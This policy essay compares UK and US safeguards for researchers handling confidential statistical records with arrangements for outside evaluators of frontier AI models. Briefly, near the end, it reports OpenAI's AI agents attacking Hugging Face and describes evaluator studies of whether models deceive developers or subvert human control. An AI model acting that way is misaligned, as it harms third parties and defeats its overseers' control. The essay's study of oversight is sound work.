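The Authority is now revising the criteria. Its consultation opened on 31 July 2026 and is due to close on 23 October 2026, according to ONS's page, though the Royal Statistical Society's *Upcoming policy consultations* gives the closing date as 31 December 2027. ONS's reasons for the review include the age of the criteria and changes in technology, society and the research community. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), the panel's chair wanted a smoother path for researchers, and the final decision rests with the Authority's board.

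The ONS draft would mostly make it easier for researchers to gain accreditation. Their degree would need to include "relevant analytical or research methods training", which could be in mixed methods, instead of a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics. Those without such a degree would need two years of applied research experience instead of three years of quantitative research experience. The training rules would be somewhat stricter. The Authority currently "may choose to provide training", and researchers must agree to take whatever it requires. Under the draft, everyone would have to complete a course, and failing it would become an explicit ground for suspension. This would change little for ONS's own users, because ONS already makes applicants pass an assessment. The Authority could also ask researchers to reaffirm their declaration.

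The proposed rules are stricter about location than the 2018 criteria. Processors would have to limit access to people physically in the UK and take reasonable steps to detect users who disguise their location with a virtual private network or similar tools. The 2018 criteria require processors to act under UK jurisdiction and obey UK law, but they contain no explicit rule about where researchers are located.

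So the draft slightly widens the group of people who qualify and tightens control over where they connect from. If accreditation were being relied on more as supervised rooms disappear, one might expect a reform to require more of researchers. The wider eligibility may mean little, though, because a third year of statistical experience probably does little to make anyone trustworthy. The location rule does more for deterrence, because British courts and employers can more easily act against someone in Britain, and a thief abroad with a stolen password would face an extra obstacle.

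The Authority is also considering a version of the scheme for health data, which the Act leaves out. According to the December 2025 minutes, the panel supported using the existing framework to accredit secure environments run by the National Health Service. That accreditation would cover only the environments, not researchers or projects.

### Three levels of access

The Secure Research Service is ONS's own trusted research environment. ONS sorts the projects in it into three levels:

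- **Level 1:** researchers may work only in a safe room, a SafePod or SafePoint, a bookable facility at the London School of Economics.
- **Level 2:** they may also work from their employer's office, if the employer has an organisational agreement with ONS.
- **Level 3:** they may also work from home, if the agreement extends to home working.

Data owners set the conditions for each dataset, and a project takes the lowest level among its datasets. The employer's status then works as a second cap. If an employer with no agreement counts as 1, one with office access as 2 and one with home access as 3, the rule comes to

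researcher's level = min(level of each dataset, level of employer)

Take one accredited researcher and two invented datasets: a wage survey at Level 3 and a set of court records at Level 1.

| Project | Employer's agreement | Researcher's level | Where she may work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage survey | Home | 3 | Home, office or safe room |
| Court records | Home | 1 | Safe room |
| Both together | Home | 1 | Safe room |
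| Wage survey | Office only | 2 | Office or safe room |
| Wage survey | None | 1 | Safe room |

The researcher in every row has the same degree, training and declaration. She can use the wage survey from home. If she wants to link wages to court records, she has to book a seat in a safe room, even to look at the wage data in that project. If she moves to a charity that has no agreement with ONS, she can no longer use the wage survey from home, although her accreditation is still valid.

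Accreditation alone therefore gets a researcher into the safe room, but to use any data there she also needs an accredited project and the data owner's consent. Access outside the safe room depends on the data owner, who decides whether the dataset may leave supervised premises, and on her employer, which has to satisfy ONS about its buildings, management and computer systems.

In Britain, researchers who work at home must meet the same criteria as those who use a safe room, with no higher tier of accreditation. The extra requirements fall almost entirely on the setting, since home workers must work on a particular computer and network at a particular address. In effect, ONS replaced a setting it controlled with one that an employer controls on its behalf. This is not quite the trade that the Five Safes argument describes, in which stricter controls on people make up for weaker controls on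 the setting.

Researchers with Level 1 data have met the same standard as those who work from home, but they still can't take the data home. The owners of those data evidently don't consider the standard high enough for home working. A defender of the trusted-researcher argument could reply that it is high enough, and that safe-room users exceed what they need. That reply could be right, but the owners' restrictions don't support it.

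### What home working requires

Hutchinson, Corti and Thomas of ONS recall in *Getting AOC connected to the Office for National Statistics* that researchers could at first reach the service only from safe rooms in ONS buildings. As demand grew, ONS introduced organisational agreements, which it calls Assured Organisational Connectivity. They were meant to assure data owners that a researcher's institution had adequate security, because owners who lost confidence would stop supplying data. Home working began as a temporary measure during the pandemic and has since become one of the three standard levels.

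A researcher who needs the data usually requests the agreement. The process can be quick if the employer is interested, but otherwise, Hutchinson and colleagues say, the researcher can spend months looking for the right people to sign. The search is tiresome, but it shows that somebody besides the researcher has to take on an obligation.

Once the agreement is in place, a researcher working from home must use an employer-approved device and connect through the employer's virtual private network. She may connect only from the home address she has registered with ONS. ONS never allows access from abroad, and it continuously monitors every access route for compliance. Connecting from the wrong location can lead to suspension and further sanctions.

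ONS or the employer could check some of these rules more easily than others. Their systems can recognise an approved laptop, and a connection from an unexpected network could alert them to a wrong location. The ban on mobile phones during a session is harder to enforce, because ONS has to let researchers use their phones to get login codes. A home worker may well have a phone camera within reach at the start of every session, with nobody there to check that the phone is put away.

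The UK Data Service, which hosts social science data at several universities, has similar rules for SecureLab, its trusted research environment. Ife and Clarke (2025), in *Homeworking for Special Licence and Secure Access Data*, explain that a project must first be eligible for home working, and then each team member must apply individually. By that stage, the data owner will have approved the project, and the service will have approved the researcher's device for use in the workplace. The service may check the computer and network again, depending on the dataset. Permission for one project does not carry over to another.

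The service also lets some researchers take less sensitive data home under a Special Licence and keep it on their own systems. It expects them to take a course in information security awareness, which universities often make staff repeat every year. Ife and Clarke warn that Safe Researcher Training, the main course for accreditation, does not count because it doesn't cover the subject. It therefore does little to protect against stolen passwords and infected laptops, which are among the risks that grow when people work outside the safe room, so the employer has to provide that training as well.

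### The penalty ladder

The fullest published list of sanctions is the UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026), issued in January. For a first decision on a breach, the service can choose from:

1. retraining, alone or with another penalty
2. suspension for 4 months
3. suspension for 6 months
4. suspension for 12 months
5. a permanent ban on controlled data, the detailed records that it keeps in SecureLab
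6. a permanent ban on all its data

The service can also refer the case to whoever supplied the data. Further possible consequences are the loss of research funding, civil proceedings and criminal prosecution. In setting a penalty, the service considers, among other things, how sensitive the data were, how far they spread, whether the researcher acted deliberately and whether it was a first breach. Researchers can appeal to the director, who may remove, reduce or increase the penalty.

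The policy also lists penalties for the researcher's institution for some breaches. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public body that funds the service, enforces some of these penalties.

| Breach | Researcher | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Using controlled data from the wrong place | Temporary or permanent suspension; funding sanction | None listed |
| Infringing SecureLab's security requirements | Temporary or permanent suspension; up to 5 years without ESRC funding | 1-year suspension; 1 year without ESRC funding |
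| Trying to identify respondents | Permanent suspension; permanent loss of ESRC funding | 1-year suspension; 5 years without ESRC funding |
| Sharing controlled data with unauthorised people | Permanent suspension; permanent loss of ESRC funding | 5-year suspension; 5 years without ESRC funding |

The service's mildest category, "procedural", covers both working in the wrong place and copying data from the screen with the intention of removing them. This seems lenient for the copying, which looks like the first step of a theft, although the listed penalties run up to permanent suspension, and the service warns that actually removing personal data may be a crime.

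A university's penalty could depend on how the service classifies a breach. A login from a hotel is access from the wrong place, for which the policy lists no penalty for the institution. It might also count as an infringement of SecureLab's security requirements, in which case the university could lose a year of ESRC funding. Under the policy, some breaches fall under two headings, depending on the details.

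The service reports that ONS has stated it "will always seek prosecution" for breaches of the 2007 Act, with two exceptions. The first is for disclosures that were both unintentional and reported by the researcher. The second is for cases where the researcher unambiguously had a reasonable belief that would serve as a defence.

The UK Data Service says the training course is also designed to stop researchers from relying on the reasonable-belief defence. A person who has passed a test on what they may disclose will find it hard to persuade a court that they thought the disclosure was lawful, though the service accepts that judges may see a particular case differently. Training therefore makes the penalty easier to enforce, as well as reducing mistakes.

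Read literally, the exceptions leave some honest people open to prosecution. Suppose a researcher accidentally includes an identifiable company in a slide and never notices, but a member of the audience reports it. Her disclosure was unintentional, but she can't use the first exception because she didn't report it herself. Her training may make it hard for her to use the second. ONS seems unlikely to want to prosecute her, and elsewhere the same policy describes prosecution as discretionary. "Always" therefore looks more like a warning than a description of practice. Desai and colleagues also knew of no prosecutions, which supports this reading.

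### What penalties on institutions add

A five-year ban on a whole university is a harsh response to one person's misconduct. The best argument for it is that it gives the university a reason to do what the data service can't. The university manages the laptops, knows who has left the project and can discipline staff. It will probably do all this more carefully if its other social scientists could lose their data and grants. Their colleagues' misconduct could then affect them too, so they have a reason to object when someone uses a project laptop in a café.

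An institution is also easier to punish than a person. A researcher can change careers or leave the country, but a university will remain and will probably still want ESRC funding. An organisation might be able to pay the maximum fine for a data protection breach, which no researcher could. The maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Still, a penalty on the employer deters a researcher only to the extent that she cares about the employer or expects it to punish her for the loss. Someone who is selling data for a large sum and already expects to lose her job if caught has little further reason to worry about her colleagues' grants. The institutional penalty deters her only if it has made the university more likely to catch her.

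It could also make the university less willing to report her. Suppose a department discovers that one of its researchers has given controlled data to a friend, and the service has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of finding out by itself. If the full institutional penalty would cost the university £5 million, keeping quiet has an expected cost of £500,000. Reporting is cheaper only if it cuts the penalty by more than 90%, to less than £500,000.

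The policy gives no such assurance. It offers leniency to users who promptly report and correct unintentional breaches, but says there is often no discretion over intentional ones. Senior colleagues and institutions can put forward mitigating circumstances, and failing to report a breach is itself punishable. But that penalty also depends on somebody finding out. A firm rule that institutions which report a rogue researcher keep their own access would probably improve detection more than a longer ban would, though it would let some careless employers off.

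## United States rules: sworn status, prison terms and research data centres

In the United States, an outside researcher who discloses confidential Census Bureau records faces up to five years in prison, compared with two in Britain. The Bureau also checks researchers' backgrounds much more thoroughly than Britain does before admitting them. Yet American researchers all still have to start in the safe room, and many have to stay there. One would expect them to have been the first to leave it if vetting and punishment could replace physical supervision.

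### How an outsider becomes sworn

The Census Bureau can show outsiders individual records only by making them something close to temporary staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) sets out the relevant sections of Title 13, the part of federal law on the census. Section 9 forbids the Bureau to let anyone except sworn officers and employees examine individual records. Section 23 lets it use temporary staff from other agencies or private organisations to help with its work, provided they swear to observe section 9. Section 214 sets penalties for sworn people who disclose protected information. The oath therefore exposes researchers to punishment, but it is also a condition of access. Without it, the Bureau could not lawfully show them individual records even in a guarded room. None of the three sections specifies where a sworn person must work.

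Special sworn status is the legal status that the Census Bureau gives outside researchers for a particular project, which must benefit the Bureau's own programmes. *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026) warns that nobody has a right to this status.

The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists the steps. Once the Bureau has approved the project, the researcher submits fingerprints and a notarised document and takes online training. She then fills in a background-check form covering where she has lived, studied, worked and travelled abroad. The Bureau reviews the file, then the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for the federal government, does the final review and interviews her in person. The process takes at least three to four months. She must belong to an American institution and have lived in the United States for 36 of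 the past 60 months, but she need not be a citizen. If she passes, she swears an oath that binds her for life.

The Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2022) describes the aim as placing applicants in a "trusted category". Its list of forms includes a credit release, which presumably lets investigators see a person's debts, and an update on foreign travel every six months. British accreditation has no equivalent of either. The American process therefore has a better chance of noticing someone whom a recruiter could bribe or pressure, and the travel updates give it some chance of noticing after the first check. The notice estimates that the Bureau's paperwork takes 45 minutes and its annual training about five hours. (The rules may change: The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026) reports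 that the Bureau invited comments on its security requirements until 8 September.)

The Bureau renews the status every year, and researchers must repeat the training each time. They may never work on a project from overseas. If they work abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends their status.

### Five years in prison, and two different fines

Congress extended section 214 to sworn outsiders in October 1976. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census*, the same amendment raised the maximum prison term from two years to five and the maximum fine from $1,000 to $5,000.

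Section 214 still gives a maximum fine of $5,000, but the Bureau's oath, as reproduced in Michigan RDC's *Disclosure Prevention*, gives a maximum of $250,000. The larger figure comes from the general statute on federal fines, section 3571 of Title 18, which applies to any individual convicted of a felony. It overrides a smaller fine in the law that creates the offence, unless that law expressly exempts the offence. An offence with a maximum prison term of five years is a felony, and section 214 contains no exemption. The Congressional Research Service says only that the higher fines may apply, but the wording of the two statutes supports the Bureau's figure.

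Section 3571 also allows a fine of twice what the offender gained, if that is more. Suppose a researcher sells a dataset for $1 million. The maximum fine becomes $2 million, and in the terms used earlier the fine on its own deters her only if

*p* × 2*G* > *G*, that is, *p* > 1/2

So even a fine that grows with the bribe won't deter her if she thinks she will probably get away with it. The prison term is added to the fine, but it stays at five years however large the bribe is.

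Two other laws, Title 26 (the tax code) and the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA), protect much of the data that researchers use alongside Census records. O'Hara and Leathard (2019), in *Georgetown Federal Statistical Research Data Center*, name both laws, along with Title 13, as the reasons the Bureau must restrict access. CIPSEA covers information that federal agencies collect under a promise to use it only for statistics. Congress re-enacted it in 2018 as part of a wider law on the use of government data.

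| | Title 13, section 214 | Title 26, section 7213 | CIPSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Census Bureau | Federal tax returns | Agencies that promise purely statistical use |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Fine named in the statute | $5,000 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Fine after section 3571 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The tax code also allows civil damages for unauthorised disclosure. Under CIPSEA, prosecutors must show that the person disclosed the information wilfully and knew that the law forbade it.

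Section 214, like the British offences, punishes disclosure, so it does not cover a researcher who works in an unapproved place or who looks up a neighbour and tells nobody. Looking up a neighbour still breaks section 9, which allows only statistical uses, but for most misconduct of this kind the Bureau has to rely on withdrawing the researcher's status.

### Why there is a room at all

Researchers once had to travel to the Bureau's headquarters to use its business records. Gray (2020), a speaker from the Boston research data centre, recalls working there as a visiting fellow in 1992, when the head of the Bureau's economic research centre wanted to open remote sites so that more people could use the data. Those sites became the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which are safe rooms on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. *FSRDC Access Topic* (America's DataHub, 2023)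 puts their number at 33 by June 2023.

The room holds no data files. Researchers use a thin client, a computer without a hard drive that displays their session on the Bureau's servers in Maryland and sends back only keystrokes and mouse movements. They cannot reach the internet or download anything. In technical terms they are already working remotely, so the room mainly adds control over who is present and what they carry in and out.

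The Bureau says it controls the building so closely because of tax data. The Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* explains that researchers on some projects can open files containing federal tax information, so every centre must meet the tax authority's physical security standards. The Commerce Department's security office runs the cameras and inspects each centre before it opens and periodically afterwards. Even researchers whose projects use no tax data must take the tax training, because they might accidentally see such data in the lab.

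The Bureau's reason is compliance with a standard that the tax authority wrote for every agency holding its data. The standard applies to the building regardless of what oaths people have taken. The Bureau does not argue that the threat of five years in prison is too weak, or that its researchers are untrustworthy.

### Who may now work from home

The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, opens home working to most of the Bureau's own data, including most files that mix census and tax records. The Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics also allow it. Six other bodies with data in the centres do not:

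- the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality
- the Bureau of Labor Statistics
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the National Center for Health Statistics
- the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration
- the Federal Reserve Board's microeconomic surveys unit

As in Britain, if one dataset in a project can be used only in the lab, the whole project has to be done there. A researcher who uses the Bureau's business records at home has to move all her work on a project to the lab once she adds a survey from the National Center for Health Statistics to it.

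The Bureau's published rules conflict over tax data. Its application guidance, revised in June 2026, allows home working only for projects with no tax data, while another Census Bureau page for applicants says that all access takes place in the centres. The guidance's restriction on tax data may be out of date, but it appears on the page with the later date. The handbook doesn't settle the matter, because it offers virtual access only to "some researchers, for some projects", wording unchanged since the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2024). Anyone planning a project with tax records would have to ask an administrator.

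A researcher on an eligible project must meet further conditions:

1. She must already have special sworn status, and her first project must begin in a physical centre.
2. She takes extra training, and her administrator assesses whether she has understood the rules.
3. She chooses a single workspace in her own home and secures it. If she moves house, the Bureau suspends her remote access until it has approved the new one.
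4. She shows the workspace to her administrator in a video inspection at least once a year.
5. She signs an agreement confirming that the space meets the rules and accepting the penalties for breaking them.

The Bureau can still refuse a researcher. It gives few reasons for its eligibility rules, saying only that eligibility usually depends on the terms attached to each dataset and that it and its partner agencies make the final decision. The tax authority's statistics director must also approve every project that uses the tax records the authority supplies to the Bureau under these regulations (Federal Register, 2024).

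Researchers benefit mostly by travelling less. A speaker in America's DataHub's *Project Update Webinar QA* (2024) explains that home access removes no administrative steps, so it shortens a project only for people who can now work more often. A researcher who could reach a lab once a month might log in from home every week. Home access also removes much of the temptation to cut corners, as the hotel example suggested.

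### What changes when the researcher goes home

The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* describes both settings, so readers can see what the Bureau gives up and keeps.

| | Research data centre | Approved home office |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Bureau badge, alarms and sensors | The researcher secures the room |
| Observation | Cameras and an on-site administrator | Video inspection at least yearly |
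| Computer | Bureau thin client | The researcher's own, running the Bureau's virtual desktop |
| Phone | May be present, with limits on use | Banned from the room |
| Activity on the server | Logged and monitored | Logged and monitored |
| Maximum penalty for disclosure | 5 years and $250,000 | 5 years and $250,000 |

The phone rule is stricter at home. The current handbook lets researchers in the lab keep a phone with them and play music stored on it, but they may not call, text or browse. At home, they may not have a phone in the room. The difference makes sense if the Bureau relies on cameras and staff to deter researchers from photographing screens in the lab, and bans phones at home because nobody is there to notice. But nobody would notice a breach of the ban either. A yearly inspection can confirm that the room has a door and a desk, but it can hardly show whether the researcher carries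 a phone into the room on other days.

Requiring a first project in the lab is probably a more useful safeguard than a background check, which covers only a researcher's past. In the lab, an administrator can see how she treats confidential data. If she leaves her screen unlocked or holds the door open for a colleague without a badge, the Bureau has a reason to keep her there. Physical supervision therefore helps the Bureau decide whom it can later trust to work without it. This should work fairly well for careless people, but a patient thief could behave well until she is allowed to work from home.

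### Severity as a substitute

Severe penalties seem to have done little to move researchers out of supervised rooms. The five-year maximum prison term has applied to sworn outsiders since 1976, yet Gray was still travelling to headquarters sixteen years later. The Bureau allowed access from home decades after that, and the maximum was still five years, so a longer sentence cannot explain the change. Better remote desktops and demand from researchers seem more likely causes.

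A comparison between agencies points the same way. CIPSEA sets the same maximum penalty for statistical agencies across the government, but the SAP Portal's *Access Modality*, a guide on the shared website where researchers apply for federal data, shows them making very different choices about location:

- The Bureau of Economic Analysis lets researchers work at home.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics refuses home access through the research data centres, but runs its own system that researchers can use from an approved place at their institution. For its most restricted files, that place must be a locked room.
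- The Bureau of Transportation Statistics requires a visit to a secure room in its Washington offices.

If the threat of prison determined how much supervision was necessary, these agencies should have similar rules. The differences must come from something else, such as the sensitivity of the data, each agency's equipment, or how cautious its managers are.

A longer prison sentence is unlikely to make up for the loss of a supervised room. In the earlier invented example of a photographed screen, the punishment would have to be fifty times as severe at home to deter the researcher equally. The American maximum of five years is only two and a half times the British maximum of two. The gain in deterrence would be even smaller if researchers doubt that anyone would prosecute, or if most of what they fear is losing their career.

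No American researcher works from home without sworn status, so a defender of the trusted-researcher argument could fairly argue that the oath and its penalties may be necessary for remote access, even if they are not enough. But the law requires the same oath from researchers who work only in the lab. When the Bureau lets someone work at home, it adds a trial period, a fixed address and inspections, while the maximum sentence stays the same.

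Agencies can keep a secure room out of habit, or because an official who relaxes a rule gets blamed for a leak and little credit for the research, so the survival of these rooms does not prove that penalties fail. A room also protects against things that no prison sentence could deter, such as a stolen password or a visitor glancing at the screen. The US government has thorough vetting and a five-year prison sentence available, but for most of the programme's history it has used both in addition to physical supervision. It has relaxed that supervision only where it could substitute other controls on the setting.

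## Agreements and laws that bind outside researchers working on AI models

No equivalent of Title 13 or the Digital Economy Act covers AI model weights. An outside researcher who tests a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) usually works under a contract with the company that built it. If she breaks the contract, the company can sue her or stop dealing with her employer. She may also have committed a crime, but legislators wrote the relevant offences to deal with thieves, hackers and spies, so the offences fit a careless researcher badly.

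### Contracts and vetting

Charnock and colleagues sort the safeguards available to a company into technical, legal and physical ones:

- **Technical:** access through an interface, encrypted file transfer, logs of who opened which files, and accounts that expire automatically.
- **Legal:** a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids the evaluator to reveal what she learns; an engagement letter, which sets the terms of the work; and rules of engagement, which lay down what she may test and how.
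- **Physical:** on-site rooms for reading documents, escorts, and screening of the people who come in.

Personnel screening is listed only among the physical measures, for evaluators who visit. A remote evaluator could sign all three legal documents without a background check.

Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the risks of grey-box access, and that companies could offer it now. For deeper access, they want physical safeguards as well. They regard white-box access as experimental and wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on a closed model. Even black-box testing runs through the company's own interface, so they don't rely on a signed agreement alone at any level of access. Their optimism rests on audits in other industries, where few auditors handle files that a foreign government would pay a great deal to obtain.

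Some risks are hard to control with a contract. Evaluators may receive a version of the model without its safety training, and a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack without copying anything. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without noticing, even if a non-disclosure agreement forbids it.

Lawsuits for damages are also a limited threat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models for both Anthropic and OpenAI, is one of the better-funded evaluators. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Even if a court awarded a developer all of that, it would probably not cover the cost of training a leading model, and METR's individual staff have far less. Losing future work is a more serious penalty, because a leak at one company would probably end METR's access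 to the other. Like the British penalties on universities, this gives METR a strong reason to watch its staff.

Rules that bind an evaluator do not deter attackers from breaking into its systems. In 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public models, and in a later incident, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic (2023) asked for third-party auditors who were security-conscious and able to protect valuable intellectual property.

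Governments vet their own evaluators more formally. In job advertisements, the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) has asked for a baseline check that includes criminal records, and has preferred candidates eligible for counter-terrorist clearance. Unlike the next level up, that clearance doesn't include a review of the person's finances. In the United States, staff of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are federal employees. Under section 1905 of Title 18, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. This is the closest American law comes to protecting model weights the way a statistics act protects confidential records, but it doesn't cover METR, and the maximum sentence for leaking a census record is five years.

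### Testing a model without holding it

A company has less need to trust an evaluator who never has the weights within reach. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial of this idea by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. They used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that hides its contents even from the people running the machine. The trial went as follows:

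1. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied a set of biology questions with the code for putting them to the model.
2. Both sides read the code and approved it. Anthropic could not see the questions, and the institute could not see the weights.
3. The enclave ran the code and issued certificates proving that it had run nothing else.

Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. But neither side had real secrets to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. Llama 3.1 405B is 270 times the size of even the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Beers and Toner say that the basic research problems are solved but the largest models will need significant engineering work. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same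 time.

The design resembles OpenSAFELY, where researchers submit code and get back results. An evaluator who took a bribe would have no file to sell, and someone who stole her password could submit code but would still need the developer to approve it. Someone must still check the results that are sent back.

This arrangement makes the evaluator less independent, because the company can refuse any test. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could compel companies to accept important research they would rather decline. OpenMined is also developing a way for evaluators to keep their code private, which would make it harder for companies to refuse tests because of their content. But it would also weaken the code review that helps prevent theft.

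An earlier OpenMined project shows that such designs can also reduce legal work. Researchers studying the video platform Dailymotion wrote their code using mock data, and the company then ran it on the real records. Because the researchers never saw those records, they and the company avoided an extensive legal review. In this project a more secure setting took the place of agreements, whereas data services that allow home working use agreements to help make up for a less secure setting.

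*Beyond the Binary* instead proposes letting credentialed researchers download AI models. The proposal is based on UK Biobank, which has had leaks, and dbGaP, an American repository of genetic data. A recruiter could buy the whole model from a researcher who had downloaded it, and a hacker could steal it from her university's server.

The proposal also includes sandboxes, where researchers use a model without direct access to its weights, but it recommends them mainly for broader, lower-risk experiments. Vetted users would download models with high-risk capabilities. This seems backwards, because the case for sandboxes is strongest for models that are too dangerous to publish, where a leak would do the most harm. Some research may need the weights themselves, but the developer could bring those researchers to its own premises.

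### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025, outside reviewers mostly worked from what a company chose to show them. For a pilot review of its risk report, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, both companies promised to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's.

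Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may still share architectural details if an assessment requires them and the request is approved internally.

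Neither report says whether the team can open weight files. The team probably can't, because the arrays in those files would reveal much of the architecture that Anthropic is withholding.

The six have signed binding agreements, whose text is not public. They work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Banning equity removes an incentive to be lenient, but it is little help in judging whether a person might sell secrets.

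OpenAI then reached an agreement with four organisations on 16 November. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cool-off periods, which presumably restrict where assessors can work afterwards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during training).

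The arrangements differ a good deal in scope:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months; agreed models and claims |
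| Goodfire | OpenAI | Training runs, studied through the model's internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has published the most about its terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team can read training records and send queries to checkpoints, which is far less access than having the checkpoint files. OpenAI may withhold material when sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards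 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI also agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

The critics object mainly to limits on what evaluators can learn and publish. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read staff conversations on Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four choices but concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's. Three safety researchers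 whom OpenAI had recently fired agree with that conclusion.

The critics read Sam Altman's promise fairly. But they rarely mention that narrow access helps security, because an evaluator who can query only one training run has less to steal.

The publication rules work like the output checks in a trusted research environment, except that the company doing the checking has an interest in what is published. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, pre-agreed categories, and METR may publicly disagree with them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four covered commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless the company formally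 confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Both companies have had their most trusted outsiders work in their offices. One reason may be that evaluators learn more when they sit near the staff, so this is not clear evidence that the companies doubt their contracts. Still, METR's team at Anthropic works on the company's machines even though it has expertise, signed agreements and a professional reputation to lose. Data services let many researchers with comparable credentials work from home.

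### Offences that cover stolen weights

The maximum sentences for stealing weights are much longer than those in the statistics acts, at least when a foreign government benefits, but prosecutors usually have more to prove. The table gives the main American and British offences, with the maximums for an individual's first conviction.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
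| Economic espionage (US, Title 18, section 1831) | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years and $5 million |
| Theft of trade secrets (US, Title 18, section 1832) | The same acts, for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years and usually $250,000 |
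| Computer fraud (US, Title 18, section 1030) | Intentionally entering a computer, or an off-limits part of it, without authority and obtaining information | 1 year; 5 years if done for gain or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Export violation (US, Export Control Reform Act) | Wilfully exporting a controlled item without the required licence | 20 years and $1 million |
| Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets (UK, National Security Act 2023) | Unauthorised copying or disclosure, for a foreign power or to benefit one, by someone who knew or should have known it was unauthorised | 14 years |
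| Unauthorised access (UK, Computer Misuse Act 1990) | Knowingly gaining access to a program or data without authority | 2 years; 5 years if done to commit a further serious offence |

Suppose an evaluator copies a model's weights and posts them online because she believes AI should be free for everyone. No one abroad is paying her, so economic espionage is hard to prove. For trade secret theft, prosecutors would have to show that she intended someone else to benefit economically. They could point to the companies that would use the model, but she could answer that she only wanted to make a political point. Under a statistics act, her motive would not matter, because the disclosure itself is the offence.

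If she instead leaves an unencrypted copy on a train, none of the American offences in the table applies, since each requires knowledge or intent. The British offence in section 66 covers recklessness, but an evaluator who is reckless with weights mainly risks action by her employer and a lawsuit.

The computer offence has a gap that matters even more for insiders, who can misuse access they were given without committing it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An evaluator who copies files she is allowed to open for her work therefore probably does not commit the offence, though trade secret law could still apply to her. She would commit it by breaking into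 a forbidden folder.

Britain has no general offence of stealing a trade secret. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student had taken an exam paper to read before the test, and the court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. If a British evaluator sold weights to a domestic rival, prosecutors would need another charge, such as fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison.

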